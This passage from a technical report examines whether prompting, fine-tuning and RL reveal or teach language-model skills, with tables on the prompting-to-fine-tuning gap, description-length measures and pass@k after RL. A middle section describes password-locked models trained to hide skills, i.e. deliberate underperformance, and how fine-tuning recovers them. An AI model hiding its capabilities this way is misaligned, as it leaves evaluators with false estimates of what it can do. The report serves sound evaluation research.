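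| OPT model | RTE | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 3 | 7 |
| 350 million | 5 | 7 |
| 1.3 billion | 8 | 3 |
| 2.7 billion | 8 | 8 |
| 6.7 billion | 1 | −1 |
| 13 billion | 0 | −3 |
| 30 billion | 1 | −6 |

With equal data, the gap was small, and for the larger models it disappeared or reversed. The fine-tuned scores are slightly too high because the researchers chose the checkpoint that did best on the test questions.

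The paper nonetheless concludes that fine-tuning beat prompting on the 30-billion-parameter model, on both ordinary and harder questions. The results above contradict this for ordinary MNLI questions. The harder questions were pairs of sentences that use the same words but may differ in meaning. On these, the two methods scored within 2 points of each other for the largest model. Fine-tuning was 6 to 10 points ahead only when the researchers picked the checkpoint by its score on the same harder questions.

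A gap near zero can mean that both methods fail. On QQP, which asks whether two questions have the same meaning, always giving the more common answer scores 63%. Only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than that, and the prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 42%. Sixteen examples were evidently too few for either method with these models.

Fine-tuning benefited more from extra examples than few-shot prompting did. OPT's context window holds only 2,048 tokens, too few for 32 RTE examples, whereas the fine-tuned models kept improving as the researchers raised the number of training examples to 128. Much of the gap in studies that use a whole training set may therefore come from the additional data. Newer models accept longer prompts, so the limit on demonstrations is less severe for them.

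### Learning an invented language

MNLI and RTE are public tests, and some models may have seen them in pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues avoided this by inventing languages, in which a set of rules generates strings of symbols such as digits. The model sees some of these strings without instructions and is then tested on new valid strings and copies that one random edit has made invalid. The score, AUC, is the chance that the model assigns a higher probability to a random valid string than to a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

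The researchers tested 18 base models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They gave both methods the same strings, and used the best number of training passes for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions for the prompt. This is a fairer comparison than most, although they did not equalise compute. Fine-tuning uses more compute in training, while a long prompt adds compute every time someone uses the model.

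For most models, fine-tuning did better than prompting with the same number of strings, and its advantage grew as the number rose. Prompting came close with Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B.

After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, all 18 models scored above 0.99. Their prompted scores varied much more. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the average was 0.78 for the Qwen and Mistral models and 0.59 for the Llama 3 models. The newer Llama-3.1-8B did worse than the older Llama-2-7B. An evaluator who had only the prompted scores would see large differences between models that could all learn the language almost perfectly.

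Fine-tuning lost its advantage over few-shot prompting when the researchers tested a model on a language that differed by one to five rules from the one it had learned. The two methods did about equally well, and both did well only when a single rule had changed. On MNLI, the same researchers found that fine-tuning carried over better to unfamiliar questions, so the tie may be specific to invented languages.

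Changing the tokens while keeping the same rules also changed Qwen2.5-7B's prompted scores more than its fine-tuned scores. The prompted scores were lowest for tokens that barely appear in pretraining text. Prompting could have a similar problem with languages that have little text online, since their words may be rare in pretraining. Mosbach and colleagues give another reason to expect a large gap for these languages. Prompting works well only with large models, and many languages have too little text to train one, so fine-tuning remains the usual method.

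### New facts in the prompt or in the weights

Fine-tuning can do worse than a prompt when the test asks for something that the examples imply but don't state. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on invented facts with putting those facts in the prompt. In one dataset of 3,600 examples, the names of some fictional celebrities always came before their descriptions. The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the name from four options.

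With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it scored almost zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because it preferred other celebrities' names that had been in the answer position during training.

The prompt's advantage was smaller when the facts concerned nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and larger on logical inferences from two statements. The prompt hardly helped when the data contained only one fact about a category and the model had to infer the rest.

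This comparison uses the same data for prompting and fine-tuning, but the model that read the facts in its prompt had already been instruction-tuned. The result therefore does not measure how far a prompted base model falls below a fine-tuned one. It does show that a fine-tuned score can itself be a poor estimate of what a model could do with the same information.

Lampinen and colleagues then used prompting to improve the fine-tuning. One of their prompts gave a model two worked examples of drawing inferences from a sentence, including reversals. The model then drew inferences from each sentence in the training set, and the researchers added these to the fine-tuning data. On the celebrity test, fine-tuning with such inferences did about as well as putting all the facts in the prompt, and on a larger set of invented facts it often did better.

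Hu and colleagues had earlier added a learned prompt, made of trained artificial tokens, to their lightweight form of fine-tuning. This raised GPT-3's accuracy at writing database queries from about 74% to 76%, but did not help on MNLI. Few-shot prompting and fine-tuning can therefore sometimes be used together, and the best fine-tuned score may depend partly on a prompt.

### Qwen and Llama base models

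The strength of the base model also affects the gap. Sadrieh and Štefánik fine-tuned their four base models on 48 datasets, using one template per dataset, and tested them on 11 datasets with other kinds of task. The scores below are again ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, averaged over many templates.

| Base model | Zero-shot | Four demonstrations | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.051 | 0.192 | 0.479 |
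| Qwen3-8B | 0.434 | 0.660 | 0.634 |

Four demonstrations closed a third of the gap for Llama and all of it for Qwen. Fine-tuning on several templates raised Qwen's score to as much as 0.673, slightly above its score with demonstrations. Unlike Qwen, the other three models scored below 0.1 zero-shot and did better after fine-tuning than with demonstrations.

The untuned Llama models mostly failed to follow the format of the prompt, and ROUGE-L gives a low score to a correct answer surrounded by other text, so part of their gap comes from failing to produce a short answer. The demonstrations also showed a model the task it was about to do, while the fine-tuning covered only other tasks. The experiment therefore tests general instruction tuning, and fine-tuning on the 11 tested tasks might have produced larger gaps.

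### Imitating the spread of human opinions

On some tasks, the base model does better than its post-trained version. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) had language models imitate people answering a survey about the American economy. It used 59 questions with four options each, and compared the models' answers with those of real respondents, both overall and for six groups such as Republicans and Protestants.

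In this test, the model writes many interview answers as if it were a member of the public, and another language model assigns each answer to one of the options. If p_i is the share of people who chose option i and q_i is the model's share, the error is

$$\text{TVD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

A model can do badly on total variation distance (TVD) by being too consistent. If 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people choose the four options, a model that always gives the most popular answer has a TVD of 0.6, while one that spreads its answers evenly has a TVD of 0.2.

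The researchers tested three base models and their post-trained versions:

| Model | Base, imitating people | Post-trained, imitating people | Base, predicting shares | Post-trained, predicting shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

All three base models imitated people better than the post-trained models did, for every group. The post-trained models gave much more uniform answers, even though the researchers sampled from them at a temperature of 1.5 to encourage variety. They also roughly doubled the differences between groups, whereas the base models reduced those differences to about 70% of their real size.

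The base models were still not very accurate. Their average error was about the same as the 0.271 obtained by assuming that every option is equally popular. They did clearly better than this baseline on a second measure, which treats a neighbouring option as a smaller mistake than a distant one.

The last two columns show the results of asking the models directly for the percentage of people choosing each option. The larger two post-trained models were better at this, and their predictions were closer to the real survey than any of the imitated answers from the same pair. Those post-trained models would be the better choice for someone who only needs the percentages, but the base model would be better for producing a varied set of written answers.

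General post-training caused these differences, since nobody had fine-tuned the models on survey answers. A base model fine-tuned on such answers might beat both versions, so the result compares the base model only with the released assistant, not with the best that training could achieve.

### The gaps side by side

A positive gap in this table means the fine-tuned or post-trained model did better. Gaps are in percentage points unless the table gives another measure, and ROUGE-L scores are multiplied by 100.

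| Type of task | Model | Prompt | Training examples | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling sentence pairs (MNLI) | GPT-3 | 6 demonstrations | 392,000 | 49 | Hu and colleagues |
| The same | GPT-3 | 6 demonstrations | 100 | 20 | Hu and colleagues |
| The same, with two labels | OPT 30B | 16 demonstrations | 16 | −6 | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Labelling text pairs (RTE) | GPT-3 | Few-shot, from another study | Training set | 16 | Hu and colleagues |
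| The same | OPT 30B | 16 demonstrations | 16 | 1 | Mosbach and colleagues |
| Eight language tasks | PaLM 8B | No demonstrations | Training sets for all eight | 19 | Liu, Geng and colleagues |
| Filling in a name (ReCoRD) | PaLM 8B | No demonstrations | Training sets for all eight | −14 | Liu, Geng and colleagues |
| Tasks absent from training | Llama 3.2 1B | 4 demonstrations | 48 other datasets | 29 (ROUGE-L) | Sadrieh and Štefánik |
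| The same | Qwen3-8B | 4 demonstrations | 48 other datasets | −3 (ROUGE-L) | Sadrieh and Štefánik |
| Recognising valid strings | 18 base models | Same strings as training | Equal numbers | Positive for most models | Ghosh and colleagues |
| Reversing new facts | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Whole dataset, instruction-tuned model | 3,600 | Strongly negative | Lampinen and colleagues |
| Imitating survey answers | Olmo 3 32B | Interview | General post-training | Negative (error 0.27 against 0.43) | Grief-Albert and colleagues |

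The gap to fine-tuned performance is largest when prompts are weak, training sets are large, or tasks require a particular label or format. It shrinks when prompting and fine-tuning use the same few examples, when the base model is strong, or when the answer resembles ordinary text. The base model can outperform the fine-tuned one when the test requires varied answers or inferences that the training data only implies. The most useful evidence comes from OPT's results on MNLI and RTE, which compare prompting and fine-tuning on the same model, examples and questions.

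These conditions vary together, so the table can't show how much each contributes. For example, GPT-3's MNLI result combines a weak prompt with a huge training set, and changing either one moves the gap by tens of points. An average over the rows would mostly reflect which studies were included. A newer model or a careful prompt doesn't guarantee a small gap either. MiMo-V2.5 was still 36 points below its post-trained version on software repair after a search for a good layout, whereas Olmo-3-7B scored higher than its RL-trained version on MATH-500 with just two fixed opening tokens.

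An evaluator who needs the gap for a particular task therefore has to fine-tune the model on that task. Using several training set sizes is more informative than using one. GPT-3 gained about 26 points on MNLI when the training set grew from 100 to 1,000 examples, and fewer than 4 more when it grew to 392,000. Someone with 1,000 labelled examples could get nearly the full benefit of fine-tuning, but with only 100 they might do better to work on the prompt.

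## Whether fine-tuning reveals a skill or teaches it

A fine-tuned model can outscore the prompted base model for two reasons. The prompt may have missed some of the base model's skill, or the training may have added to it. Only the first reason makes the prompted score a loose lower bound. If V(e) is the true score with prompt e, S_B is the base model's skill within budget B, and A(θₙ) is the accuracy after fine-tuning on n examples, the gap is the sum of two parts:

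$$A(\theta_n) - V(e) = \underbrace{[S_B - V(e)]}_{\text{missed by the prompt}} + \underbrace{[A(\theta_n) - S_B]}_{\text{added by training}}$$

Suppose a model scores 50% with an evaluator's prompt and 80% after fine-tuning. If the best prompt within budget would score 75%, the evaluator's prompt fell 25 points short and training added 5. If the best prompt would score only 55%, the evaluator's prompt fell 5 points short and training added 25. The evaluator sees a 30-point gap in both cases and cannot tell them apart, because nobody can try every prompt.

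*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues against assuming that supervised fine-tuning reveals skills while RL creates them. Supervised fine-tuning can use answers written by people, samples that passed a checker, or solutions copied from a stronger model, and these may have quite different effects. The paper counts training as elicitation if it only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do. To apply this definition, an evaluator needs some way to find out what the base model could do.

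### Recovering a skill that researchers had hidden

The split between revealing a skill and teaching it is easiest to measure when researchers already know how skilled the model is. Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which answer well only when the prompt contains a password. A model's score with the password measures the skill in its weights. The researchers hid skill in writing code, solving MATH problems, criticising faulty code and answering MMLU questions, mostly in models with about 7 billion parameters, then tried to recover it without the password.

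Few-shot prompting did not recover the locked models' hidden performance. On MATH, they performed poorly when given 1 to 10 demonstrations without the password. With the password added, they scored well until the prompt grew too long for them to read in full. Fine-tuning recovered much more. On tasks with long written answers, training on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than 4. MMLU required a few hundred, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

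A single solved problem can't contain the mathematics needed for thousands of others, so fine-tuning on one must have revealed a skill the model already had rather than taught it. Models fine-tuned only on problems from one area of mathematics also did as well across all areas as models fine-tuned on a mixture. The few-shot score was a valid lower bound on the locked models' skill, but few-shot prompting recovered almost none of what the researchers had hidden.

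The experiment is weaker evidence of how often prompting fails on ordinary base models. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the MMLU model to answer badly even after a correct demonstration, and they consider their models a poor test of prompting in general. *The Elicitation Game*, a later study of models with hidden skills, found that prompting could recover the skill on multiple-choice questions. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the models the researchers had made harder to unlock.

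A skill that nobody hid on purpose may also take more training to reveal. The locked models had practised giving good answers whenever they saw the password, which probably made those answers easy to bring back. Very small models trained from scratch to hide a skill needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models that had learned to hide it later. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore regard their results as better evidence about deliberate underperformance than about ordinary failures of prompting. Even if a base model needs thousands of examples, fine-tuning might still be revealing a skill it already had.

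### Training only a few of the weights

For ordinary models, nobody has a password to supply the reference score. One alternative is to restrict how much the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained small, randomly chosen sets of parameters and left the rest of the model as it was. If A_k is the accuracy after training k parameters, the share of the gap recovered is

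$$\frac{A_k - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where A_base is the pretrained model's accuracy and A_full is its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Training only 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. For a model that went from 40% to 80% under full fine-tuning, those shares would correspond to scores of 60% and 78%. A logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share recovered. The pattern held across several model families, sizes and kinds of task.

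Because the researchers picked the parameters at random, the choice itself contained no information about the task. Fewer parameters might be enough if they were chosen better, so the counts are upper bounds on the number required.

The lower figure is strong evidence that fine-tuning often reveals skill. In the common 32-bit format, 100 parameters can hold 3,200 bits of information, about as much as 400 letters of plain text. That is enough to correct a bias towards one answer or to switch to another output format, but not to store much knowledge of a subject. The model must have drawn nearly all of that knowledge from the weights that stayed fixed.

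The 95% figure is harder to interpret. Ten thousand parameters can hold 40,000 bytes, about as much as a long magazine article, and an article can teach a reader something new. Fine-tuning could therefore teach a model a new skill while changing only a small fraction of its weights. Answering this objection requires measuring how much information the training put into those weights, since 40,000 bytes is only the maximum.

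### Counting the bits that training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose such a measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. It uses a model's predictions as a code. If the model gives the correct answer probability p, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits to state that answer. An answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit, one with probability 1/8 takes three, and a nearly certain one takes almost none.

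Suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a base model and the same training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends Bob the first answer in a code based on the model's predictions. They both train their copies on it, and she sends the second answer in a code based on the updated predictions. By the end, Bob has the same fine-tuned model as Alice. The total length of her messages is the description length:

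$$\text{MDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here x_i and y_i are the i-th question and answer, and θ_{i−1} stands for the weights just before the model trains on them. Not all of these bits improved the model. If the final model θ* is still unsure about new questions, it too would need some bits to state each answer. Let L_test(θ*) be the average number it needs on questions held back from training. Subtracting this cost for n questions leaves the excess description length (EDL), the information from the training answers that helps the model predict new ones:

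$$\text{EDL} = \text{MDL} - n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per answer, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first reaches that loss after four examples, while the second improves steadily over 1,000.

| Model | EDL after 100 examples | Per example | EDL after 1,000 examples | Per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improves after four examples | 3.6 bits | 0.036 | 3.6 bits | 0.0036 |
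| Improves steadily | 4.5 bits | 0.045 | 450 bits | 0.45 |

After 1,000 examples the two models predict equally well, but the second has taken in 125 times as much information. The two models' scores would match each other both before and after fine-tuning.

These are the patterns that Donoway and colleagues associate with revealing and teaching. When training reveals a skill, EDL per example falls as the dataset grows, because later examples add little. When training teaches a skill, EDL per example may rise at first. This can happen if the model has to learn many separate pieces before it does well on new questions. With ten equally common pieces and random examples, it would take on average

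$$10\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \cdots + \tfrac{1}{10}\right) \approx 29$$

examples before the model had seen every piece once.

The question "What is 2 + 2?" illustrates what it means to reveal a skill. A base model might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", all of which are correct in some setting. If the three replies are equally likely, specifying which one is wanted takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits. A single example then shows the model how to reply to every later sum, but doesn't teach it to add, because it already could.

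One check on EDL is to train a model on random answers. The model can memorise them, but this doesn't help it with new questions, so EDL stays near zero however long the training lasts. However, EDL also counts learning that has nothing to do with the skill under test, such as learning to begin each reply with "The answer is". Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

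### What the measurements show

*Bits That Count* applied the measure to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. In many cases, a few bits from a single example brought out a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model a skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

The best evidence that the measure tracks prior skill comes from experiments that change that skill. In one that Donoway and colleagues describe, researchers first taught models multiplication written with an operator symbol. Fine-tuning on a later task then showed the pattern of revealing a skill, although without the multiplication training it had shown the pattern of teaching one. The information thresholds for the task also fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. Since the task was the same, the difference must have come from the models'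 prior skill.

Most of GPT-3's large gain over prompting on MNLI appeared when Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it on 1,000 examples. Here too, we can roughly estimate how much information the labels contained. A label with three equally likely values carries about 1.6 bits, so 1,000 labels carry about 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes. That is far too little to teach a model English, so GPT-3 must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. This estimate leaves out anything the model learned from the example sentences themselves.

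Counting bits also answers much of the objection about small changes, because training uses only a little of each weight's capacity. Donoway and colleagues compared full fine-tuning with lightweight fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, and looked for the point at which the lightweight method began to do worse. That point was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when training revealed a skill, and above 1 bit when it taught one. At the lower rates, 10,000 weights would hold 100 to 1,000 bits, though they have the capacity for 320,000. The researchers don't yet have a theory that explains the thresholds.

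However, even a few bits can teach a model something new. Picking one name out of 32,768 takes 15 bits, so 15 bits are enough to tell a model who won an election held after its pretraining. If the test's only question is who won, the score would rise from 0% to 100%, and all of the gain would come from teaching. For a small EDL to be good evidence that fine-tuning revealed a skill, the test must require far more knowledge than that many bits could specify.

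A large EDL is weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught the skill than a small EDL is that fine-tuning revealed it. EDL depends on the training method, and a method that learns slowly can use many bits to bring out a skill that another method would bring out quickly. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the method fixed when comparing models or tasks. Their analysis covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to RL.

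Some cases fall between revealing a skill and teaching it, such as when a base model has every component of the skill but cannot combine them. Qu proposes testing the components separately before any post-training, to help predict what the training can achieve. If a model can multiply and can read a word problem but fails when it has to do both, fine-tuning may only teach it to combine the two. The prompted score on the full task would then fairly reflect what the model could do before fine-tuning, but it would not reliably indicate how much training the model needed.

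### From a few bits to a better prompt

Even when a few bits of training reveal a skill, a prompt may not be able to. This report defines skill for fixed weights, and changing 50 parameters breaks that condition. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise don't credit a model with capabilities that only fine-tuning can reach. Their locked models are known to have a suitable prompt, because the password is one. For an ordinary base model, a small EDL makes it more plausible that a better prompt exists, but the evaluator still has to find it.

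Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, argues that a suitable prompt always exists if there is no limit on its length or on computation. The prompt would contain the whole fine-tuning dataset. If so, nearly every gap would be a failure of prompting, given a long enough prompt and enough computation. But the proof depends on the result that transformers, the type of network behind these models, can in principle carry out any computation. That result shows only that some setting of the weights would work, not that the weights of a particular base model will.

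Experiments also give reason for doubt. Ghosh and colleagues tested 18 base models, and most learned an invented language better from fine-tuning than from the same strings in a prompt. This result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the prompts were finite, but evaluators can only use finite prompts.

Needing a better prompt to bring out a hidden skill matters less once a model's weights are public, because an attacker can then bring it out by fine-tuning with little data or computing power. Teaching the model a missing skill would take more data or computing power, which Donoway and colleagues give as a reason for safety evaluators to care whether a skill is hidden or missing.

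### Fine-tuned scores are lower bounds too

A model's score after fine-tuning depends on the training recipe, which includes the examples, the prompt template, the number of passes and the learning rate. The score from one recipe is therefore only a lower bound on what fine-tuning could achieve within the same training budget, and it has to meet the same conditions as a prompted lower bound.

The password-locked models show that fine-tuning can fail to bring out skill a model certainly has. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned these models on solutions by Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than they did with the password. Adding more of these solutions didn't close the gap. On code critiques, even training on good reference answers left the models performing well below their level with the password. Training on critiques written by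 the strong model worked significantly better, probably because the locked model could imitate them more easily.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk* gives two reasons why fine-tuning could fail to bring out a model's full skill. The model might solve a task best with a strategy no human would use, in which case training it to imitate human solutions would hold it back. Fine-tuning may also need more examples than the evaluator has.

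The layout of a prompt can still limit a model after fine-tuning. The chat version of GPT-3.5 made illegal chess moves at rates from about 5% to just over 25% across prompts that nearly always produced a recognisable move. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference between prompts that gave the game so far as one block of standard notation. But the fine-tuned model still made more illegal moves when each move was a separate chat message than when the game was a single block. More training might have closed the gap, and a base model might behave differently. Still, an evaluator who had fine-tuned only on separate messages would have underestimated how well the model could play.

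When the gap is small, the prompt and the first training run may both have missed the same skill. Fine-tuning again with a different template and better examples helps check this. A higher score would show that the first run fell short, while a similar score would make a large hidden skill less likely but not rule it out.

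## Whether many samples from a base model show the limit of later training

Counting bits can't yet show whether RL reveals a skill or teaches one, so researchers have mostly compared pass@k before and after RL. With a suitable selector, a base model's pass@k is a lower bound on its skill. Some readers also treat it as an upper limit on what RL can get from that model. If a base model solves 70% of a test's problems at least once in 256 attempts, they would expect RL to raise its single-attempt score towards 70% but not past it.

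This reading depends on three premises:

1. If the base model fails a problem in all k attempts, with k large, the problem is out of its reach.
2. RL can only make more likely the solutions that the model already samples.
3. Training on problems the model can solve doesn't bring others within its reach.

If all three hold, the RL-trained model can't solve any problem that the base model missed. The base model's pass@k would then cap the trained model's pass@k, and therefore also its single-attempt accuracy, which can't be higher than its pass@k.

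### Base models catch up as k grows

The main evidence for a ceiling comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), in which Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks each answer. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six benchmarks. They drew 128 answers per problem on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva (university-level science problems), and 1,024 on AMC 2023 and AIME 2024.

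The RL-trained models led at small k, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, RL-trained models that started nearly 30 points ahead fell behind as k increased. The pattern was the same on programming and visual problems, although those experiments started from models that were already post-trained.

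The RL-trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their starting models. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the RL-trained model solved one that its starting model missed, and missed four that the starting model solved.

Base models' successes after many attempts could have been lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model produced sound reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 such problems, and the RL-trained model for 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that a model could sometimes answer without reasoning. The base model then produced sound reasoning at least once for 5 of 6 rarely solved problems, leaving out one unclear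 case, and the RL-trained model for 4 of 6. Guessing evidently doesn't explain most of these successes, though the AIME check covers very few problems.

In a further experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad mathematics, and tested it as training went on:

| Training steps | New Omni-MATH problems, one attempt | New Omni-MATH problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
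|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 95.4% |

After 150 steps, the trained model roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts, and it fell behind only with more training. The researchers also tried five other RL algorithms. Three of the six resulting models finished slightly above the base model on the new Omni-MATH problems, and all six did on MATH-500, by at most six problems. These results look more like a tie followed by a decline than a fixed limit.

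Yue and colleagues limit their claim to the RL methods of the time. They found that a model trained on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k. A base model's pass@k therefore doesn't limit what supervised training on a stronger model's solutions can achieve. They also gave the base models no demonstrations, to keep the prompts equal. A better prompt might have raised the base models' scores, just as a two-token opening brought Olmo-3-7B level with its RL-trained version on MATH-500.

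### How RL loses rarely solved problems

RL can lower pass@k because it trains on far fewer answers per problem than an evaluator samples. GRPO, the algorithm in most of these studies, draws a small group of answers to a problem and gives each a reward r_i of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. It then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here r̄ is the group's average reward and σ_r is its standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, its A_i is about 2.65 and each wrong answer's is about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every r_i − r̄ is zero, and so is σ_r. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero, so every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

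This happens often on problems the base model rarely solves. Zhou calculates that if the model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92.3% of the time. An evaluator who draws 256 answers to the same problem would find a correct one about 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on easier problems keeps changing the weights that all problems share, which can make a rare solution even less likely.

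Much of the training on easier problems also does nothing for pass@k. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measure the benefit by differentiating pass@k with respect to the success rate p:

$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

If a model solves a problem in 1/8 of its attempts, its pass@256 on that problem already equals 1 when rounded to 14 decimal places. More training on the problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of solutions the model writes. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, its average single-attempt score on Minerva and another hard benchmark rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

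If RL loses rare solutions in this way, protecting them should prevent the loss. Zhou tested this by drawing eight answers to each training problem from the base model. If all eight were wrong, training used that problem only to keep the model close to the base model's predictions. Ordinary GRPO lost an average of 654 problems that the base model rarely solved, and the protected version lost 91. Pass@256 on new Omni-MATH problems was 69.1% for the base model, 68.3% with ordinary GRPO, and 73.0% with protection.

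The reasoning about missing rewards doesn't depend on the exact figures, but the figures need to be replicated. One of Zhou's three GRPO runs has the same four scores as the 150-step run by Yue and colleagues, although Zhou describes 1,000 updates. Another table in the paper lists 201 lost problems of all kinds, fewer than the 654 rarely solved ones, so the two counts can't refer to the same set of problems.

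### Why k failures don't show zero probability

The first premise treats failure in k attempts as proof that the model can't solve the problem. If the success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of k failures in a row is (1 − p)^k. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^k = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/k} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{k} \approx \frac{3}{k}$$

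The approximation works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996.

| Attempts, all failed | Exact upper limit | 3/k |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.57% | 4.69% |
| 256 | 1.16% | 1.17% |
| 1,024 | 0.292% | 0.293% |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 0.030% |

The limit shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, derive the same limit for 256 attempts and treat it as a sign that the success rate is low, not that the problem is impossible.

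A success rate too low for a test to detect reliably can still be high enough for RL to use. Suppose 1,000 training problems each have a success rate of 0.1%. A test with 256 attempts per problem would find no right answer to about 77% of them. But a training run that samples eight answers per problem on each of 20 passes would produce 160,000 answers. Even if the success rate never rose, about 160 of those answers would be right, and GRPO could reward them.

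The same arithmetic affects studies that count newly solved problems. If an evaluator drew another 256 answers from the unchanged base model, about 23% of the problems with a 0.1% success rate would be solved the second time, and some problems solved the first time would be missed. If the model has not changed, gains and losses are equal on average, so the difference between them is better evidence of a real change than the number of gains.

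### Problems that became solvable after training

Cai and colleagues tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, and counted 538 cases in which a starting model missed a problem in all 256 attempts. After training, the models solved 226 of these. The total number of such cases fell only to 350, so the trained models must also have lost 38 problems that the starting models had solved, but luck can't plausibly explain so many more gains than losses.

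Their method combines RL with fine-tuning on a teacher model's solutions. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per training problem to find problems at or just beyond the limit of the model's ability. The teacher wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those solutions before running GRPO. Ordinary RL without the teacher lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while the full method raised it by 9.8. The teacher's solutions are therefore the most likely reason for the improvement, although the researchers also chose the RL problems by difficulty in the full method.

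Several of the starting models had already been post-trained. Qwen2.5-7B, the clearest case of a base model, solved 15 of 50 problems after training that it had previously missed. The base model's single-attempt score on MATH-500 was 17.7%, about half the 34.5% that Yue and colleagues measured, so it may have missed some problems only because of the test conditions.

Yuan and colleagues trained without a teacher. During ordinary RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B became able to solve some problems it had missed in 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number. When the researchers trained only on problems with no correct answer among eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks. Their method penalised wrong answers directly instead of comparing them within a group, so the model could still learn to avoid its usual mistakes when every answer in a group was wrong. This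 left more probability for other solutions. The result weakens the second premise, because RL can make a correct answer more likely without first sampling one.

There is an apparent exception to the usual crossing pattern in tool use. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions needed two searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With one attempt, the RL-trained model scored slightly lower than the starting model, 0.335 against 0.363. It moved ahead at about four attempts and led by 0.81 to 0.77 at 64.

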